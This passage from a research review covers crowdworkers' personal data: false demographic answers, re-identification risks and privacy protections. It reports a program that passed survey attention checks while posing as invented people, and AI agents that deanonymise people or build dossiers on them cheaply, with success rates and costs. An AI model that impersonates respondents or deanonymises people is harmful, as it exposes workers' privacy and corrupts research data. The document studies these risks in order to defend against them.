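One reading of this evidence is that requesters have little reason to ask about demographics routinely. Traits usually explain less than a tenth of the variation in labels, and often only 1 to 5 percent. A worker's past labels are a better guide to how that worker will label new items. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the questions take workers' time and can put their privacy at risk. Questions that add almost nothing are also hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the rule that requesters may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

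The other reading is that averages over many texts and people hide the cases that matter most. A dataset may have only a few comments that use slurs against women, and gender may make no difference to how people rate most of the others. The average effect of gender would then be tiny, but a majority vote on those few comments could still hide what women think, as Denton and colleagues warned. The 2023 Orlikowski study covered toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues say they would expect information about groups to help more when the texts concern those groups. They cite a study in which gay and other LGBTQ workers found attacks on their own group more toxic than others did.

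There is strong evidence against using demographics to guess an individual's opinion, but also fairly good evidence that groups can differ in how they label texts about those groups. The specific combinations of group and text that researchers report often fail to replicate, however. There is therefore little support for attaching a standard form on age, gender and education to every labelling task, and more for asking about a trait that is relevant to the texts, provided that enough people with that trait take part.

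The last condition is difficult to meet. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 400 people in each group if each gives one rating. DICES kept 104 people for its 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, on average fewer than nine per combination. Each person rated hundreds of conversations, but the extra ratings give more information about that person than about others of the same age and ethnicity. Hu and Collier recommend checking how much traits explain in a small sample before paying for large simulations. The same check could spare thousands of workers pointless questions, but a small sample would reveal only large differences.

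## Do workers answer personal questions truthfully?

Researchers who calculate how much of the variation in a dataset gender or age explains usually assume that workers reported both truthfully. But workers may give false answers to protect their privacy or to get into a paid study that would otherwise turn them away, and some have a chatbot answer for them. The cause matters because a check that stops one kind of false answer may encourage another.

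### Lying to protect privacy

For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) asked workers in the United States directly whether they answer personal questions truthfully. The survey paid $2.50 for about ten minutes and was open to people with at least 100 completed tasks and a 97 percent approval rate. It collected 207 responses in a week. The researchers discarded 59 as spam or incomplete, which leaves 148, although the published percentages fit a total of 152.

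One question read: "Are there certain types of questions that will cause you to answer untruthfully?" Workers could tick as many topics as they liked:

| Topic | Workers who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Age | 52.0% |
| Gender | 41.5% |
| Education | 32.2% |
| Offensive content | 20.4% |
| Their own mental health | 18.4% |
| Something else | 9.9% |

Those who ticked "something else" mostly mentioned requests for a phone number, name or zip code.

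Another question asked when workers would answer untruthfully. Of the respondents, 79.6 percent said they would do so if a question felt like a privacy violation, and 17.1 percent if they were concerned that someone might use the answers against them. Some feared that requesters would hold their education level against them. Huang and colleagues also quote a worker on Reddit who answers honestly except about mental health. The worker said that requesters had been known to send the police to check on people, and that an extra $2 wasn't worth that risk.

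These figures show what people say they would do, which may differ from how often they do it. The workers may also have answered less carefully than the researchers hoped. About 70 percent said they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, a result Huang and colleagues call surprising. It is hard to believe, because a 2018 study put the median wage on the platform at $1.77 an hour.

A rough calculation also suggests that workers lie less than the survey implies. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 41.5 percent of each give the wrong gender, regardless of how they label. Women then make up 58.5 percent of the workers recorded as women and 41.5 percent of those recorded as men, so the measured gap between the two groups is only 17 percent of the real gap. Sap and colleagues measured a gap of 0.34 standard deviations in how women and men on MTurk rated racist posts.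 With that much lying, the real gap would be about 2 standard deviations, and gender would have to explain nearly all the variation in the ratings.

Workers' answers are also consistent. Two 2012 studies, one by Mason and Suri and one by Rand, found that 99 percent of MTurk workers' demographic answers stayed the same over time. But a worker who always understates their age by ten years gives consistent answers too, so the real rate of lying on such questions is unknown. It is probably well below 40 percent for gender, and may be higher for questions that feel more intrusive.

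### Lying to qualify

Workers may also lie for money. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on MTurk and found that a substantial number of people misrepresented their demographics or the products they owned to take part. Sometimes researchers stated the eligibility criteria. In other cases, workers guessed the criteria because the same study had already rejected them or because they had seen similar studies. For example, someone rejected for not owning a dog can try again and claim to own one.

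Even a small payment can lead some people to answer untruthfully. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a University of Pennsylvania study that offered people money to take a survey about flu vaccination. Between 10 and 23 percent misled the researchers about whether they were eligible.

How much false answers damage a study depends mostly on how rare the target group is. Suppose 1,000 people answer a screening question, and 20 of them belong to the group a researcher is looking for, such as speakers of a particular dialect. All 20 say so. If 3 percent of the other 980 falsely claim to belong, the study admits about 29 impostors along with the 20 real members, so about 60 percent of its participants are not in the target group.

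If g is the group's true share of the respondents and f is the share of outsiders who falsely claim to belong, then:

share of impostors = f × (1 − g) ÷ (g + f × (1 − g))

With f at 3 percent and 1,000 respondents, this gives:

| Group's true share | Real members | Impostors | Impostors' share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 20% | 200 | 24 | 11% |
| 2% | 20 | 29 | 60% |
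| 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 86% |

If 10 percent of outsiders lied, 98 impostors would join the 20 real members.

This kind of fraud therefore poses little risk to a study that compares women with men. It is a bigger problem for small groups, which researchers often recruit deliberately because ordinary samples leave them out. A dataset's documentation might list 49 of the people who labelled the texts as speakers of a dialect when only 20 were, and a later user could not tell which 20.

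Impostors also hide real differences. Suppose 60 percent of the group's members would call a comment offensive, but only 40 percent of other people would. In the mixed sample of 49, about 48 percent would be expected to call it offensive, so the researcher would see a gap of about 8 points instead of 20. Similarly, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.08, and detecting it would take roughly 2,400 people in each group rather than 400. The researcher might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the group's views don't differ from other people's.

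This assumes that impostors label as they normally would. Someone pretending to belong to a group may instead guess how its members would answer. The dataset then records a stereotype, and the gap could even be too large.

Some of the fraud is organised. Leib Litman of CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, found social networks where people swap advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman concluded that much of what looks like automated answering comes from people abroad who speak little English and want the money. Any age or country attached to a bought account may be the seller's.

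### Letting software answer

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys as an invented person. For each run, Westwood gave the program an age, gender, race, education level, income and home state, and it kept its later answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

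The invented people were also believable. Rent rose with income, and older people were more likely to own their homes. One 88-year-old had three children but spent no time at their sports events, because they had grown up. The program gave consistent answers to a short Big Five questionnaire, including the items that researchers word in reverse to catch careless responses. Yang and colleagues dropped workers who contradicted themselves in their brand survey, but that check would probably not have caught the program.

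In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that answering a survey well is much easier than getting into one. Platforms such as Prolific follow each account over time and check devices and behaviour, so a program would also need a credible account history. They distinguish a person who uses a chatbot to help with some answers, a person who gives a program the link to a survey, and a program that works inside a panel with no person involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second and withheld the code, so others can't test the result. One of the five works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

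Researchers have since measured how much of this happens on real platforms:

| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific-funded study (2026) | Responses with text probably not written by a human | About 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | People who failed at least one of five tests for AI | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
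| Xu and Malkin (2026) | Answers written with a chatbot's help | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |

The figures for MTurk differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. The first comes from Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood, who declined to work on that study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

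Independent results are less favorable to the platforms, but they also show wide variation between platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed. If honest people on Prolific fail equally often, they make up about two in five of those who failed there. In that case, a researcher who refused to pay everyone who failed would punish many honest workers.

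Zhang and colleagues also hired an expert who knew all the tests to build a program that could beat them. The tests never caught it, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1. Such programs would therefore lose money for now, though the cost of running them will probably fall.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found nobody using a program that operates the browser by itself. The problem in their surveys was chatbot help, which does less harm to demographic data because a worker who pastes an essay question into a chatbot may still tick the right age. But in datasets such as PRISM, participants also describe their values in their own words, and a chatbot would make those statements sound more alike than the people are.

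*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may not have been using a chatbot, but one answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

Researchers miss many chatbot answers. Among researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 percent reported to Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen chatbot answers, compared with 60 percent of those with more than five years' experience of collecting it. The less experienced may miss them. Of the 44 researchers who noticed chatbot answers, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them with no special treatment. Apart from speed, the signs that researchers most often relied on were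 features of the writing, such as a generic style, which are absent when a worker only ticks a box for an age range.

False answers of this kind can change results. Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the MTurk sample, much higher than the 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the responses that had failed the tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer significant. MTurk has closed, but researchers still use datasets collected there in its last years.

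### Remedies and what they cost in privacy

The simplest way to reduce lies told to protect privacy is to ask fewer personal questions. Huang and colleagues advise requesters to keep such questions to a minimum, explain why they need the answers, promise that nobody will hold the answers against the worker, and let people decline. When Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 11 of the 155 chose not to give their gender. An option to decline helps requesters because they can see which answers are missing but can't tell which are false.

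This does little to stop people who lie to get paid. The best protection against them is to ask the question before anyone knows what it is for. A requester can put it among several others in a short survey that pays everybody, and later invite only the people who qualify, so nobody gains by guessing. If this cut false claims from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, about 5 of the 25 people admitted in the earlier example would still not qualify, and misclicks alone might produce that many.

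Deleting the answers of the 975 people who don't qualify would protect their privacy, but the requester would then find it harder to spot someone who came back with a different answer.

Repeating the question some weeks later works well against carelessness. If 3 percent of outsiders tick the wrong box by accident each time, only roughly one in 1,000 will do it twice. Repetition works poorly against deliberate liars, who can simply remember what they said, and worse against a program like Westwood's, which kept a record of its earlier answers. It also requires the requester to keep a code that links each person's answers over time.

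Identity checks are stricter. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification", and *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), from the survey company Verasight, describes that firm's checks, which include phone numbers, public records and location. These make it much harder to run many false accounts. An official document can confirm someone's age, but not whether they are conscientious, have experienced harassment or find a joke offensive. The checks also require details, such as names and phone numbers, that some of Huang's workers said they would lie about.

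Other checks record workers as they answer. Xu and Malkin recommend recording and analysing keystrokes, and Rilla and colleagues list spoken answers and webcam recordings, while noting the privacy concerns. A full keystroke log can contain text that a worker typed and then deleted, so someone who starts to describe an illness and then decides against it may still have disclosed it. Workers who know about the recording may write less, or invent more. Xu and Malkin's measures against chatbot use, which included blocking copy and paste, reduced it but did not necessarily improve the data.

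How much privacy workers lose to verification depends partly on who does the checking. If a platform verifies a worker's age once and tells requesters only that the person is over 18, each requester learns less than they would from a copy of a passport. The platform still holds the passport, though, and the worker has to trust it to keep the document separate from their survey answers.

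## Can a worker be identified from a published dataset, and what prevents it?

Researchers usually replace names with codes before they publish a dataset. The data are then pseudonymised, but someone with the list that links codes to names, or with the right clues, may still be able to work out which person a record describes. This is called re-identification. Data are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the person. For crowdworkers, the clues can include the platform's own code for the worker, answers the worker gave elsewhere, ordinary facts such as age and region, and anything the worker wrote.

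### The worker ID

Many requesters assumed that MTurk's worker ID meant nothing outside the platform. UT Austin's *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013) describes the common belief that workers and requesters could not learn each other's identities. In March 2013, Lease and several collaborators announced in *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* that outsiders could use the ID to get personal information about some workers.

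Amazon used the same code for a person's MTurk account and their public Amazon customer profile, which appears beside their product reviews. Typing the code into a search engine could bring up a full name and a photograph. Rob Miller of MIT, one of the study's researchers, found his own profile this way by accident. According to thevergetoday's *Amazon mechanical turk users study finds half have public profiles*, a copy of a 2013 news report, about half of the workers had a public profile and 30 percent showed a full name. Of 1,000 workers, 80 percent did not know about the link or were unsure of it.

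It is unclear how long this remained true. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* and Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* both warn researchers that the ID leads to other Amazon services, but they rely on the earlier findings rather than new tests. In *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, a worker, psadil, searched for their own ID and found nothing. They had joined only recently, however, so the ID may not have had time to spread. Amazon Mechanical Turk's terms in force in July 2026 still linked each worker's account to their Amazon customer account. Amazon could therefore connect the two, but this doesn't show that a stranger still could.

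MTurk's closure prevents new worker IDs from appearing but doesn't protect workers whose IDs are already in public files. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) covers payments, refunds and account history but doesn't mention old worker IDs. A worker can delete a customer profile, but not the copies of a dataset that other people have downloaded. Even if an ID no longer leads to a name, it still links all the datasets in which it appears.

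In the 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues, 51.3 percent of workers said they knew that worker IDs existed and had not changed their behaviour as a result. This figure probably overstates how many understood the risk, because a worker can know about the ID without knowing that it might lead to a photograph. *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, an earlier survey of 435 workers by Xia, Wang and colleagues, found that some worried about losing their anonymity and some reported phishing or stalking.

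### Answers linked across surveys

A constant ID also lets one requester collect a person's details a little at a time. Kandappu, Sivaraman and colleagues (2013), in *Exposing and Mitigating Privacy Loss in Crowdsourced Survey Platforms*, tested this on MTurk, with approval from an ethics panel at their university. Over several days they posted three surveys that seemed to have nothing to do with each other:

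- A survey about astrology services asked for the worker's star sign and the day and month of their birth.
- A survey about online matchmaking asked for gender and year of birth.
- A survey about mobile phone coverage asked for a zip code.

Each question made sense in the survey where it appeared. But the worker ID was the same in all three surveys, so the researchers could put together the full date of birth, gender and zip code of anyone who had taken them all. Of the 400 workers, 72 had given enough information to be identifiable. A fourth survey asked people to describe their smoking and coughing "anonymously", and the researchers could infer the respiratory health of 18 of the 72, including how likely they were to have tuberculosis. The experiment took a few days and cost less than $30.

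Kandappu and colleagues relied on earlier research showing that those three facts usually point to one person, and they don't describe looking up anyone's name. When they surveyed 100 workers afterwards, 73 said they hadn't known that anyone could profile them like this and wouldn't have taken part if they had. Those 73 included 15 of the 18 workers whose health the researchers could have exposed.

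At least one similar case seems to have happened outside a study. Xia and colleagues cite news reports that politicians used MTurk to gather data from workers and their Facebook friends, then matched the profiles to voter records.

The method depends on truthful answers, so a worker who gives a birthday one month off largely defeats it. The false answers that workers admitted to Huang and colleagues therefore seem fairly sensible, though they cause trouble for researchers. The method also depends on each worker keeping the same ID, and any platform that gives requesters permanent worker IDs creates the same risk. If two research groups publish datasets containing the original IDs, someone else can join the datasets without ever posting a task.

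### Combinations of ordinary facts

Someone without the worker ID may still be able to identify a worker from quasi-identifiers, which are facts that identify nobody alone but may identify a person in combination. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that zip code, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about 87 percent of people in the United States.

The share is so high because there are about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender. In a zip code with 8,000 residents, most combinations therefore match nobody, and most of the rest match exactly one person.

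Suppose a researcher publishes the profiles of 100,000 workers, with each person's age in years (50 values), gender (2), state (50) and education (6). That gives 50 × 2 × 50 × 6 = 30,000 combinations, or about three workers for each. With N workers spread evenly over K combinations, any other worker has a 1 in K chance of having the same combination as you. The chance that none of them does is:

share of workers who are unique = (1 − 1/K)^(N − 1) ≈ e^(−N/K)

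For the zip code, N/K is 8,000 ÷ 58,400 = 0.137, and e^(−0.137) is 0.87, which happens to match Sweeney's figure. (Real zip codes vary a great deal in size.) For the invented dataset, the results are:

| What the researcher publishes | Combinations | Workers per combination | Unique workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years, gender, state, six education levels | 30,000 | 3.3 | 4% |
| The same, plus five ethnic groups | 150,000 | 0.67 | 51% |
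| Ten-year age bands, gender, four regions, three education levels, five ethnic groups | 600 | 167 | Almost none |

Adding a question about ethnicity raises the number of workers with a unique combination of answers from about 3,600 to about 51,000. Using broader categories for age, place and education then leaves nearly every worker sharing a combination with someone else, even with ethnicity still in the dataset.

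Real workers are not spread evenly, and this is worse for some of them than for others. Suppose the five ethnic groups make up 60, 20, 12, 6 and 2 percent of the workers, and everything else stays even:

| Group's share of workers | Workers per combination | Unique within the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 51% |
| 12% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 6% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2% | 0.07 | 94% |

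The overall share of unique workers falls from 51 to 33 percent because so many people are in the largest group. A researcher who checked only the total would think the data had become safer, although nearly everyone in the smallest group is unique. Workers are also unevenly spread across ages and states, so a 66-year-old from a minority in a thinly populated state is much easier to identify than a 30-year-old from the majority in California. The people researchers most want to describe are therefore often the easiest to identify.

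A person who is unique in a dataset may not be unique in the country. The United States has more than 200 million people in a 50-year age range, so each of the 150,000 combinations describes over a thousand of them on average. A stranger who finds a unique record can't tell which of these people it describes, but someone who knows that a colleague took part can find the colleague's record, because only one fits. Crowdworkers who mention a study on a forum or at home let other people know that they took part.

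### Free text and writing style

Workers' free-text answers often contain more clues to their identity than their multiple-choice answers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can use such clues. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent used a summary of what each person had written to search the web for a match. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

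Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent attempted the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research and, as far as the researchers could check, correctly identified nine of the scientists. It probably got two others wrong.

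Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, including those in creative and ordinary office jobs, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The gap between 3.4 percent and nine in 33 is mostly due to whom the researchers chose. A scientist who describes a project has probably published a paper about it under their own name. Most people's work leaves no such public record, so a typical worker who captions photographs is probably much less likely to be identified than a chemist who describes a thesis while correcting a chatbot. This difference matters more as requesters turn from open marketplaces to vetted specialists.

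Writing habits can also help identify someone. Lermen and colleagues give the example of a person who never capitalises sentences, a small fact that becomes useful when combined with others. Style and taste are probably weaker clues than facts about a career. When the researchers linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, their method found 45.1 percent of the matches, and 99 percent of the matches it claimed were correct. When they linked Reddit users' accounts across film communities, which offered less information than a job history, it found 2.8 percent at the same level of accuracy. An older method found 0.1 percent in the first test and none in the second.

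Ratings can also identify a person. In a well-known attack, researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews using only a few of each person's preferences. A worker's labels on several hundred comments are just as distinctive, but an attacker would need a second, named source with the same person's opinions on the same comments, which rarely exists for hate-speech labels.

Workers are easiest to identify from conversations. A program that removes names would still leave the region, the unusual skill and the child's school year in the RealPersonaChat persona.

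### AI agents and old datasets

Most of these methods existed before AI agents, but they took hours of skilled work, and hardly anyone would spend that long investigating a stranger who labels tweets. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (December 2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues argue that the effort required was people's real protection, and measure how much less is needed now. Their agent writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can search or buy. The agent and three professional investigators answered the same 88 questions about the family, relationships and location of seven consenting volunteers.

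爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results:

| | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours each | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the professionals at about an eighteenth of the cost, and outperformed them with a larger budget. In a separate test, 89 volunteers read full dossiers about themselves, which cost about $100 each to produce. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. The agent occasionally found affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses.

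The comparison was small, and the investigators couldn't visit places or interview anyone, which is a large part of their job. Ninety-seven percent of the volunteers found at least one mistake by the agent. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3 percent of the claims were false, according to the Russian news report *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). In one case the agent mistook the family cat, which had a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister.

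The agent also needs a name to start from and enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name. It profiles known people and doesn't, by itself, put names to anonymous records. But an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built could first find the name, at a cost of $1 to $4, and a second agent could then write the dossier.

An agent can also help someone start from a known person and find their record, which may be the greater danger for crowdworkers. Searching a public dataset this way used to be difficult because the searcher needed the person's age, education and region, but an agent can now collect these cheaply. If only one record matches, and the searcher knows that the person took part, they can link every other answer in that record to the person.

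Old datasets are particularly exposed because researchers chose their protections when attacks were expensive. Investigating 1,500 free-text profiles at $284 a person would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Attempting to identify all of them would now cost between $1,500 and $6,000 at the prices Lermen and colleagues report. Purely structured data are also cheap to attack. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), a study of records of people's movements, reports an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt. The study didn't include a comparison without AI agents, so the exact savings from using them are unknown.

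An attacker needs a motive as well as money. Few people would pay even $2 to learn that a neighbour once marked street signs in photographs. The main concern is datasets that link a detailed profile to mental health, political beliefs, racist attitudes or years of private conversation. Wrong matches in these datasets are also a danger, because anyone wrongly matched to someone else's answers has to prove that they never gave them.

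### Random codes and broader categories

The easiest protection is to replace each worker ID with a random code before anyone outside the team sees the data. Huang and colleagues note that many requesters delete the IDs instead, but then nobody can tell which labels came from the same worker, and much of the research on disagreement becomes impossible. A random code keeps that information. Each worker's code should be different in every dataset, and the researcher should delete the list that connects codes to IDs after paying everyone. A code calculated from the ID by a public formula is much weaker, since anyone with a list of worker IDs could run the formula on all of them and look for matches.

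Platforms and their partners can replace worker IDs automatically. CloudResearch, for example, offered a setting that changed an ID such as "ABCDEFGHJKL" to "TP_1UPKSI2WHSJ4" in the files a researcher downloaded.

Using separate codes for each dataset slightly hinders research, because nobody can check whether two datasets share workers. This matters if a researcher uses one to train a program and the other to test it. New codes would have stopped outsiders from joining published files, but not Kandappu and colleagues, who were the requesters and saw the original IDs. New codes also leave every other clue to a worker's identity in the data, which is why the law may still treat the data as personal.

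Broader categories make workers harder to identify from their quasi-identifiers. In the invented dataset, they raised the average number of workers per combination from less than one to 167. But they also erase differences that some studies look for, such as the one between South Asian and East Asian women in the chatbot safety ratings. A researcher can sometimes choose which detail to give up. Someone interested in ethnicity may not need states, and could publish five ethnic groups with no location.

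Broad categories also protect the smallest groups least. In the uneven version of the dataset, each combination of categories would contain 500 people in the largest ethnic group but about 17 in the smallest.

### k-anonymity

A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it is shared by at least k records. If k = 5 and the quasi-identifiers are age band, gender, region and education, anyone who knows these facts about a worker will find at least five matching records and has at most a one in five chance of picking the right one from those facts alone.

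To put every worker in a group of at least five matching records, a researcher decides which columns an outsider could plausibly know, merges categories until most combinations have at least five records, and deletes or blanks the rest. Deleting records alone won't work if the categories are too fine. In the first version of the invented dataset, with 30,000 combinations, about 57 percent of workers share their combination with fewer than four others. Once ethnicity is added, more than 99 percent do, so the researcher would have to delete almost every record.

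The few records left to delete after merging will mostly belong to people from small groups. A team that recruited 20 speakers of a rare dialect so that they would be represented might have to remove them to protect their privacy. Smaller studies have this problem across the whole dataset. In PRISM, dividing the dozen or so participants from a typical smaller country by gender and five age bands leaves about one person per combination.

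k-anonymity also has two gaps. If all five matching workers gave the same answer to a question about depression, an outsider learns the answer without knowing which record is whose. And the rule covers only the columns the researcher thought of. Someone who knows how a friend answered three or four of the questions in a 500-question survey can use those answers as quasi-identifiers as well. With that many columns, practically every record is unique, and merging categories until they weren't would leave nothing worth studying.

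### Group results and added noise

A safer choice for such data is to publish results for groups and keep individual records private, although this limits what other researchers can ask and check. Group results can still reveal an individual's answer if a researcher publishes them again after the group changes. Suppose 20 workers rate their own health at an average of 3.00 out of 5. One more worker joins, and the average rises to 3.10. The total has gone from 60 to 65, so the new worker answered 5. Rules about minimum group size don't prevent this, because groups of 20 and 21 can both meet the minimum.

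Differential privacy was designed for this problem. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what a researcher publishes, and usually works by adding random noise. The formal promise compares two datasets that are identical except that one person is missing from the second:

probability of any published result with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without the person

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The researcher chooses ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.1, so a particular worker's participation can make any result at most about 10 percent more likely. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds whatever else an outsider knows, including anything an AI agent might find later, and no other technique discussed here offers that.

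Differential privacy makes published results less accurate, especially for small groups. To publish a count with ε at 0.1, a researcher typically adds noise that averages about 10 people in either direction. This hardly matters in a group of 2,000, but in a group of 12 the published number could be almost anything from zero to 25. Every further result adds to the total privacy loss, so the researcher has to decide in advance how many results to publish.

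Kandappu and colleagues built an app, Loki, that removes the need to trust the researcher by adding noise to each rating on the worker's own phone before sending it. The user picks no, low, medium or high privacy and sees the altered answers before they leave the phone. Of 131 students who used it to rate lecturers, 18 chose no privacy, 32 low, 51 medium and 30 high. The averages were still usable. One of the researchers averaged 4.72 out of 5 in the noisy ratings, compared with 4.61 in the university's own survey.

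One lecturer's score is weak evidence, but averaging many answers to the same question reduces the noise in Loki's results. If the noise on each rating has a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in an average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2. Comparing groups is harder. If the noise is as large as the natural spread of the ratings, it doubles the variance, so a comparison that needed 400 people per group would need 800. Loki handled only ratings, and its designers say it could extend to multiple choice but not to free text, which is where most of the newer attacks begin.

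### Protecting free text

Researchers normally protect text by removing names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li tested this method on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. They masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews whose subjects AI models could identify, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3 percent of them.

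Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy. But some models detected the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. People who plant false information about themselves may do no better. According to 爱范儿, a volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper and changed some personal details online. The agent reported that the person seemed to be deliberately blurring the record, and checking the girlfriend used only 5 percent more of its budget.

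False details also damage the data. A researcher can't study how nurses use chatbots from interviews that describe half the nurses as teachers, although changing the name of a hospital would probably do no harm.

Instructing the AI model to respect privacy is another possible barrier. When Wen and Li did this, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, the largest drop of any defence they tried. But in 37 percent of the cases where the model withheld a name, its search had already found it. Dataset owners also cannot control the instructions a model receives. Two of the five best performers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards.

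This leaves controlled access as probably the best protection for conversations and life stories. The researcher keeps the file and gives it only to people who apply, say who they are and agree not to identify anyone. StreetCrowd's designers use a light version of this, asking researchers to e-mail them. Stricter versions let approved researchers analyse the data on a secure computer without downloading it.

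Controlled access keeps the data intact, so others can still check the results and ask new questions. It takes time, and somebody has to answer requests for years after the project's funding ends. Students and researchers without a well-known institution may find it harder to get access. A person who breaks the agreement can still do harm, but the owner knows who had a copy, which isn't true when a public file is downloaded anonymously. Controlled access works only if it is in place from the start. If a dataset has been public since 2018, the owner can close the download page but can't recall copies already downloaded.

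Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research on structured data generally found that the only effective defence was not to release it, and they suggest reconsidering the release of text in the same way. Withholding data seems too strict for most labelling tasks, where workers write nothing and researchers can publish the labels under random codes with no profiles, but it is hard to argue against withholding personal conversations.

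A researcher who is unsure whether a dataset is safe to release can first ask a team to try to identify people in it, as a determined outsider would. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes such a test on search-engine queries anonymised under an EU law. The team spent 283 hours, about three per confirmed match, and estimated the labour cost at roughly €105 per match. A few confirmed matches in a small trial would be reason enough not to publish. Finding none is weaker evidence that the dataset is safe, because later tools may find matches that the trial missed.

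### Profiles in the worker's own browser

Protections applied at publication all rely on the requester being honest and careful. *Addressing Repetition in Crowdsourcing* (van Berkel, Schneiders and Jacobsen, 2022) starts from a different problem, that workers repeatedly have to give their age, gender and income, and sometimes retake the same 50-question personality test. It proposes a browser plugin similar to autofill for addresses and credit cards.

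The first time a worker answers such a question, the plugin offers to save the answer on the worker's own computer. When a later task asks for the same thing, the plugin recognises a tag the requester has put in the form and offers the stored answer. It enters the answer only if the worker approves, and the worker can edit or delete anything. Van Berkel and colleagues prefer this to the profiles kept by platforms such as Prolific, which they say reduce workers' privacy and make it harder to leave the platform. They also suggest that answers could expire, since personality changes over long periods.

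The design would reduce the personal information that a platform holds in one place, so a single leak would expose less. It wouldn't make a published dataset safer, because the requester receives the same answers as before. It might even make the dataset less safe. Van Berkel and colleagues hope that easier entry will let requesters collect richer information, and a worker who can share 50 personality answers with one click may think less about it than one who has to type them.

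The plugin would, however, have a record of every fact a worker had given out, and to which task. It could therefore warn them that a phone survey asking for a zip code would complete the set of identifying facts begun by the astrology and matchmaking surveys. Neither the platform nor the requester has much reason to give such a warning. Van Berkel and colleagues don't propose this use, and they hadn't built the plugin or tested it with workers.

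## Is the consent that workers give informed and free?

Random codes and controlled access protect workers after they have handed over their answers. Consent comes earlier, when a worker decides whether to take part. US researchers take their standard for it from medicine, partly because of the Tuskegee study. Between 1932 and 1972, researchers promised 399 poor Black men free healthcare, observed how their syphilis progressed, and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available. Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974, and the commission's Belmont Report appeared in 1979. The text, which the US health department publishes as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, has three principles:

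- Respect for persons: researchers should let people make their own choices, and protect those who are less able to.
- Beneficence: researchers should avoid harm, and weigh the risks of a study against its benefits.
- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly, so researchers shouldn't pick people just because they are easy to recruit or manipulate.

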